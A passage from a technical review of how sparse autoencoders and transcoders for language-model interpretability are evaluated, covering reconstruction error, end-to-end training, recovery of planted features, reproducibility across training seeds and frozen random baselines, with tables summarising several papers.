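Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. Noise spread evenly over all directions again did much less damage than the reconstructions. Errors along the new directions generally did about as much damage as the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two matched closely for SAEs across a wide range of L0 values. At other layers, the comparison varied in ways they couldn't explain.

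The claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful has therefore not held up, at least in GPT-2. They do much more damage than evenly spread noise of the same size, but roughly as much as a random mixture of real features. This is still disappointing, because an SAE that had captured what the model uses should leave most of its error in directions the model uses little, and so do less damage than the random mixture.

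Anyone repeating the test should report the KL for the reconstruction and for a difference between two real activations, scaled to the same length as the reconstruction error. Leaving tokens with massive activations out of the baseline helps, because random vectors with the full covariance would otherwise mostly point along PC1.

### What the error consists of

If errors resemble mixtures of features, a larger dictionary might remove them by learning the missing ones. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this with the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the error into two parts:

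$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Here $Bx$ is the linearly predictable part and $r$ is the remainder. An SAE that never reconstructs the second coordinate has an error of $(0, x_2)$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Errors from choosing the wrong latents need not be linearly predictable.

The map predicted about half of the error vector on activations not used for fitting, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variation, and over 90% in many cases. The map did more than undo shrinkage, since its predictions pointed well away from the original activation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

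The part of the error that the map doesn't predict, $r$, matters most for larger SAEs. In the middle layers studied, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the predictable part, while $r$ stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equal. If the pattern continues, widening that SAE at the same L0 can't reduce its FVU by more than half. The fitted curve flattens out before reaching that limit, leaving some predictable error at any width. Allowing more active latents does reduce $r$, but makes the code denser.

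This is an extrapolation from dictionaries of limited size, and in other layers $r$ fell somewhat as width increased. But wider SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones, so they weren't fixing a random selection of the earlier failures.

$r$ contributes to the model's loss of performance rather than being harmless noise. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Both parts restored performance roughly in proportion to their size.

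It is less clear whether $r$ consists of something other than missing features. New SAEs trained on $r$ left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the predictable part. The latents trained on $r$ were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences suggest that $r$ has fewer learnable features, but they are small enough that it may still contain some.

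A better encoder didn't help much either. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but chose latents with a slower search, total FVU fell by 3–5% and $r$ hardly changed. The same kind of search helped more in Mendoza-Smith's experiment, so the share of error due to the encoder evidently depends on the SAE. For one residual stream SAE, the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

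### Training on the model's output

A more direct remedy is to train the SAE on how much its reconstruction changes the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They put the reconstruction into the frozen model during training and minimised the KL divergence from the original output, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss includes no reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

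They also trained a version that keeps the activations at later layers close to their original values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \lambda\|z\|_1 + \beta \sum_{k}\|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|_2^2$$

The sum runs over the layers after the SAE, $x_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ in an unmodified run, and $\hat{x}_k$ is the activation after the splice. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen so that splicing in each one raises the model's loss by a similar amount.

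| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Splice cost, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, splicing in either end-to-end SAE increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase from the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a larger dictionary didn't close the gap. The end-to-end version that also matches later activations scored no worse than the ordinary SAE on automated interpretability.

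Lee and Heimersheim's perturbation experiments show how end-to-end SAEs achieve a low splice cost. Their reconstructions are often far from the original activation, but moving towards them barely changes the output at first. KL stays low until the distance from the original reaches about 50, then rises steeply; the average distance between two real activations at that layer is 82. For ordinary SAEs, KL rises much as it does along the realistic random directions. End-to-end training therefore moves the error to where the model is less sensitive.

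It is less certain that end-to-end training finds more important latents. Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along individual latents' directions, expecting latents from end-to-end SAEs to have stronger effects. But at an L0 of around 30, latents trained only on KL had the weakest effects of the three types. They cautioned that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

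Much of the improvement is possible without full end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, with the two terms scaled to equal size. This reduced the extra loss from splicing in the SAE by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the time when the SAEs had 40 or more active latents. With 20, it did worse and hadn't finished converging.

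A very small change to the SAE achieved over half of this gain. Karvonen limited the correction to each weight matrix to rank two, so its effects could span only two directions, too few to add thousands of missing features. Other small corrections placed after the SAE also achieved about 60% of the gain, but added little once the SAE had been fine-tuned. Much of the performance lost by splicing in an ordinary SAE therefore seems to come from a simple error that several methods can fix.

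Reducing the loss increase from splicing in an SAE didn't reliably improve other scores. Fine-tuning raised ReLU SAEs' scores on sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered their scores on removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and RAVEL scores fell. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored lower than fine-tuned ones on several tests, including RAVEL, though their loss was similar. Karvonen suggested that the end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret with current methods. The scores are equally consistent with these SAEs having learned worse latents.

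### Whether the model takes the same path

As Braun and colleagues recognised from the start, training on output also creates a risk that the reconstruction might produce the right output through computations the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model's output depends on the sum of two coordinates, and the model handles each coordinate in a different layer. If the activation is (2, 0), a reconstruction of (0, 2) gives the same output, so the KL is zero, but the calculation now runs through a coordinate that was zero in the original activation.

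The paper's results support the concern. SAEs trained only on KL had much larger errors at every later layer than ordinary SAEs that increased the model's loss by the same amount when spliced in. They also learned quite different latents from different random starts, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. Adding the later activations to the loss largely fixed both problems, bringing the errors in later layers close to those of an ordinary SAE and making the latents recur between runs.

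Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested the objection more directly on a small four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders trained on KL, some on clean inputs and others on sequential inputs, which carry the errors of earlier replacements. They tested each set on both kinds of input. A transcoder that really copied its MLP block should work about equally well on both.

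| Inputs during training | Rise in loss with the same inputs (best case) | Rise in loss with the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 nats | 2.9 to 3.5 nats |
| Sequential | 0.32 nats | 1.6 to 2.2 nats |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Unfamiliar inputs could also cause some of the damage, but they alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 3 nats. Transcoders that the researchers trained one layer at a time, without exposure to one another's errors, raised the loss by only 0.56 to 0.99 nats when inserted together.

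The experiment was part of the paper's argument for its own method, which decomposes the model's weights and raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under every test condition. The result doesn't apply directly to a single end-to-end SAE, which has no other SAEs to compensate for. But for replacement models built from several parts trained together, it is strong evidence that a small increase in loss from splicing under the training conditions isn't enough.

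Training on KL also makes the rise in loss from splicing in the SAE a weaker check, because the SAE has been optimised for almost exactly that quantity. Braun and colleagues defend this objective by arguing that we want SAEs to explain more of the model's performance. That is a reasonable training goal, but evidence that the SAE preserves the model's computation then has to come from a different measurement. Squared error at later layers is one such check, and it takes little extra compute because the splice run already computes those activations.

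Even if activations match at every layer, a transcoder may not perform the same computation as the part of the model it replaces. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to copy a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. When the input (1, 1, 1), followed by zeros, recurred often enough in the training data, the transcoder learned a single latent that responded to this whole input and produced the whole output. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active latent instead of three, but the original layer has no such unit.

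A small change to the input shows the difference between the memorising latent and the real layer. Suppose the latent subtracts 2 from the sum of the first three coordinates and writes the result to all three outputs. It gives the correct answer for (1, 1, 1), but for (0.9, 1, 1) it returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the real layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). In the toy model, Olah largely removed the memorising latent by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small input changes.

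Transcoders that write to several later layers can more easily skip steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose computation is known, they can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that produces the same behaviour.

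## Test whether the right features were found

Olah had designed the layer that the transcoder was copying, and so could tell that the transcoder had learned the wrong latent. Nobody knows the correct features of a language model in this way, so researchers have to use substitutes. They can build artificial activations from features they chose and check whether an SAE finds those features, or they can train the same SAE several times on real activations and check whether it learns the same latents each time.

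### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. To make each activation, they switched every feature on or off independently at random, with about 20 on at a time. They then multiplied each active feature by a coefficient near 1 and summed the results. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the approximate number active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

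They compared four kinds of SAE:

- TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so the number per activation can vary around an average of 20.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first few latents and then larger and larger groups.

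When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable.

An SAE can explain 67% of the variance with the wrong directions because it has 3,200 directions to choose from in a space of only 100 dimensions. Even in a random dictionary, the latent closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. That one latent accounts for 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length, and an encoder that can pick 20 latents can account for much more.

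Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

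Squared error favors common features because it is averaged over activations. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it fires, so the most common feature here counts about 20,000 times as much as the rarest. The most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the rarer half produce less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. This means the score can stay high when a rare ability is lost, just as the splice cost can stay low.

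### When L0 is wrong

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 to the true value because they had made the data. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of setting L0 wrongly. They planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated firing and an average of 11 active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE learned the features exactly when L0 was 11, but when L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

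They then built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong latents had 2.73. If we chose between them using a plot of reconstruction against L0, we would throw away the correct dictionary.

A small example shows why mixing features in one latent can improve reconstruction. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are active together on 20% of tokens, each is active alone on 15%, and neither is active on the remaining 50%. The SAE may use only one latent per token.

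| Latent directions | Squared error when one feature is active | Squared error when both are active | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Tilting each latent towards the other feature halves the error. Even a small tilt helps, because for a small angle $\theta$ the error added on tokens with a single feature grows like $\theta^2$, while the error removed on tokens with both features grows like $2\theta$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

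When features are correlated in the data, a latent mixes in a positive amount of the features that tend to fire with its own and a negative amount of those that tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

Setting L0 too high also produces mixed latents, but many of the other latents are still correct. This mistake is easier to undo than setting L0 too low. The SAE still learned the features when L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and went up to 11.

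With a real model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents. Mixed latents share components, so the overlap should rise as L0 moves away from the correct value, and in the planted data it was lowest at an L0 of 11. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also about where sparse probing worked best. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100. But the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at picking the best one. On one Gemma layer the curve was almost flat over a wide range, and at high L0 it tracked probing performance less closely.

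### Merged and absorbed features

An L1 penalty, the sum of coefficients in the basic SAE loss, also favors the wrong dictionary when one feature never appears without another. Suppose "animal" is the direction (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), and every token about a dog is also about an animal. The activation for a dog is then (1, 1). The correct dictionary reconstructs it with two coefficients of 1, which adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A dictionary whose second latent points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it just as well with a single coefficient of 1.41, which adds only $1.41\lambda$. Since "dog" never occurs alone, lacking a separate direction for it doesn't increase the merged dictionary's reconstruction error, and its L0 and loss are both lower.

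The "animal" latent now doesn't activate on dogs, although the model represents a dog as an animal. Researchers call this absorption. Someone reading the passages that activate the latent would see plenty of other animals and might never notice that dogs are missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together, like French and legal language in the earlier example.

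Training may not reach a merged dictionary even if it has a lower loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 features planted in 64 dimensions. Depending on the setting, from none to all of the features belonged to pairs in which one could fire only with the other. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty across ten settings. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error that works out to less than 0.2% of the variance. No SAE recovered the full dictionary or contained a latent that merged two features.

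The criterion was strict, since each of the 256 features needed its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. But the SAEs weren't close. Over all 200 fits, only 0.42% of the features had such a latent. The median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, where random directions would give about 0.35. Doubling the length of training at the most promising setting moved it from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then covered the whole planned grid of 165 settings with a faster optimiser, and another 3,300 fits produced no recoveries and no merges. (A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered 256 features.)

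In this case L0 would have revealed the problem. The true codes had 4 to 8 active features, while the learned codes had 75 to 123 active latents, more than the 64 numbers in the activation. Plascencia counts even tiny coefficients as active, which may inflate these figures, but the SAEs look more like the identity map than a sparse code. Korznikov and colleagues' result is more worrying, because their SAEs had exactly the right L0 and still found the wrong features. Plascencia's main contribution is to show that a theory of which dictionary minimises the loss may not describe the one that training finds.

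### A larger planted dataset

These experiments are small, and the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built something closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. About two-thirds of them belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings can't fire together. There are also correlations between features across the whole set.

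They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. They measured recovery by pairing latents with features one to one and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, to measure how well each latent's firing predicted the firing of its closest feature.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but did badly on both measures of recovery. They choose latents one at a time, much like the slow search in Mendoza-Smith's experiment. Matryoshka SAEs did best on recovery despite poor reconstruction, so choosing a method by variance explained would have meant choosing the wrong one.

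Varying the number of dimensions helped explain the reversal. Fitting the same features into fewer dimensions makes their directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, variance explained fell for the other SAEs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its feature recovery got worse. Its more flexible encoder seems to use accidental overlaps to reduce the error without learning the features themselves. A better encoder usually improves reconstruction, but the dictionary may not improve with it.

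The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four kinds of SAE on this dataset. They measured recovery as the average best cosine between true and learned features:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Average best cosine |
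|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77.3% | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

They read this as confirming that an SAE can explain much of the variance and still recover the features poorly, and they are right. BatchTopK explains 89% of the variance with an average best cosine below 0.5. But in the same table, apart from one near-tie, the SAEs that explain more variance recover the features better. Variance explained would therefore have ranked these SAEs almost correctly, although its value is a poor guide to how many features any of them found.

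Matryoshka ranks last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so I would not treat either ranking as settled.

### Whether planted features resemble real ones

A language model's features may be nothing like the planted ones. Some may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and add that there may be "unknown unknowns", but they argue that planted data gives SAEs the best possible conditions. Every activation really is a sparse sum of directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails here has little hope on a real model. They also point out that their dataset reproduces patterns seen with language models, where Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but do well on other benchmarks, and Matching Pursuit SAEs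 reconstruct well but do poorly on those benchmarks.

The reply works only if the planted problem is easier than the real one in every respect, and it may not be. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need around a billion features to be this crowded. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the corresponding cosine is more than twice as high. A trained model might also arrange its features so that those that fire together don't interfere, which random directions can't do. The SAEs in SynthSAEBench have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which rules out full recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they think real SAEs are also too narrow.

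The results for TopK show how uncertain it is that success on planted data transfers to real activations. TopK was far ahead on planted data, but Korznikov and colleagues found that on real activations it beat versions with frozen random parts by no more than the other SAEs did. They conclude that its advantage came from the simplified setup. TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, which suggests that the independence of features in the simplified setup can't be the whole explanation.

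The percentages shouldn't be carried over to real models. A recovery rate of 9% on planted data doesn't mean that an SAE for Gemma has found 9% of Gemma's features. But the experiments do refute the inference that an SAE with a good reconstruction score at a low L0 has found the right directions. That inference was supposed to follow from sparsity alone, and these data are sparse by construction.

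### Training the same SAE twice

Training an SAE several times from different random starting values avoids the objection because it uses real activations. If the SAE finds features that are really there, the starting values shouldn't matter much.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their total similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

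Two runs shared 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, two runs shared 30%. Chance can't explain the matches, because random directions in a space this large almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. The runs clearly find some of the same features, but no single run finds close to all of the features.

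Some of the latents without counterparts were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing from that description with 87% accuracy. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't mean that another run would find the same latent.

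Sharing fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs. In the 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function's many local optima and conclude that SAEs diverge as they get larger.

The comparison is only fair if the SAEs start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Matches between those SAEs could result from the shared seed, so they aren't good evidence of shared features.

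### Reconstruction settles long before the dictionary

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked reconstruction loss and the similarity of dictionaries trained from different seeds. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average latent had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its closest match in another run.

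Even that figure needs a baseline, because the model's activations have only 128 dimensions and two random dictionaries would score about 0.30. Any average of best cosines should be reported with this chance level, which Liu derives from the dimension and the number of latents. Liu also found that resetting inactive latents during training raised the similarity to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without resets, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have wrongly suggested excellent reproducibility.

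The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 million tokens, the loss recovered was already very close to the reference. Using Paulo and Belrose's criterion, they counted how many latents on Gemma-2-2B matched the reference:

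| Training tokens | ReLU, latents matched | BatchTopK, latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The low numbers partly reflect the cosine threshold. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but the directions were mostly still far apart. Matched latents can also respond to quite different inputs. In one ReLU example with a moderate cosine, the latent trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code.

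Even the stricter figures may overstate agreement. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, agreement would probably be lower with different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when SAEs trained on a full dataset and on a random fraction of it should learn the same features. Both must minimise the same objective, the samples must be large enough to represent the data, training must reach the best solution, and there must be only one best set of features. Collecting more tokens meets the sample-size requirement, but it can't make the best solution unique.

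### Whether the subspace recurs when the latents don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement between seeds is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They matched only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

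The unstable latents mattered much less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable latents still worsened the variance explained and the next-token loss far less than removing stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. The result holds for typical latents, but a few irreproducible ones can still matter a great deal, as Delisle and Tan's tiles show.

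Their explanation is that some features share a small subspace, and each run picks different axes for it. They tested this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the plane. An SAE can therefore find the right subspace but represent it with arbitrary directions.

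For GPT-2 the evidence is weaker. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents in one run also summarised those in other runs well. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents span the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59% to 65%). Even random subspaces that large overlap substantially, so the match between runs is weaker evidence than it would be for 20 features in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

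Longer training didn't remove the problem either. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It also depended on the kind of SAE, and not in the direction that variance explained would suggest:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
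| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising L0 in the TopK SAEs improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. This trade-off is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

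Picking the ReLU SAE from this table because its latents recur would be a mistake, since the identity map from earlier recurs perfectly. Where a merged or mixed latent gives a lower loss, as in the dog and low-L0 examples, training favors it in every run, so the same mistake can recur. Recurrence is useful mainly for ruling latents out. If someone wants to name a latent or steer a model with it, and it disappears under a new seed, a recurring subspace isn't enough to support the claim about that latent.

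## Train the same method with random parts

A latent that recurs in every run can still score well for reasons other than what the SAE learned. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance. To find out how much of a score comes from learning, we can fix part of the SAE at random values, train the rest as usual and see how far the score falls.

### The three frozen baselines

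Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with 3,200 planted features, built three baselines of this kind for SAEs on real activations:

1. **Frozen decoder.** Draw every decoder direction at random and never update it. Only the rest of the SAE learns.
2. **Frozen encoder.** Draw every encoder vector at random and never update it. This fixes which inputs each latent responds to most strongly. Training can change only the threshold at which the latent fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
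3. **Soft-frozen decoder.** Start from random decoder directions and let training move them. After each step, pull back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways to draw the random vectors. One picks directions uniformly, and the other uses the covariance of real activations (estimated from 100,000 tokens), so that the vectors tend to point where activations vary most. They kept the better one for each baseline, which was the covariance version for the frozen decoder and the uniform version for the other two.

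Their main experiment trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The baselines used the same data, data order and training settings as the fully trained SAEs. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card, so adding all three baselines takes four times as much compute. They repeated the comparison on layer 19 of the same model and on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B.

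### What the baselines scored

At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the frozen decoder 58% and the frozen encoder 60%. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, averaged over three runs. The last row shows how a decomposition with no information about the activation would score.

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
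|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| No information | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

To score interpretability automatically, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe and test 200 latents from each SAE, using 100 passages per latent, half of which activated it. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an average score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, but some of the best looked like real concepts. The latents they picked out from the baselines included ones for future deadlines, measurements and words about kindness.

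They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so the standard scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Whether the baselines really match

The paper's summary gives baseline scores of 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for RAVEL, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. These scores come from more than one baseline, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every score. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on RAVEL, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

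The gaps also look smaller than they are because most of these scores don't start at zero. Guessing gives 0.50 in probing. On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing also averages 0.50, because it never changes the intended fact and always leaves the others alone. In one failed run, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained 0% of the variance but still scored 0.50 in probing and 0.485 on RAVEL.

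The frozen decoder in the table has 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over the floor in probing with one latent, but only 25% on RAVEL. The frozen encoder has 62% in probing and 64% on RAVEL. On the two other layers, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL. The baselines scored close to that, but so would an edit with no effect.

Which half of the SAE a score uses also matters. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so good scores on these two tests are less surprising than they seem. Training still constrains the encoder by pushing it to activate each latent when its random direction helps the reconstruction. But the frozen encoder is the more direct control for both tests, and it did clearly worse on both. RAVEL and variance explained depend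 on both the encoder and the decoder.

Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, and its directions are not random in the way the name suggests. A direction of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is a perpendicular direction of length one that training chooses freely. The learned component can therefore have a length of up to 0.6. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so $\mathbf{u}$ can point almost exactly along a feature and give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 completely random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09.

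Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table sets them beside the frozen decoder with the same uniform start, for BatchTopK SAEs.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Longest possible learned component | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
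| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

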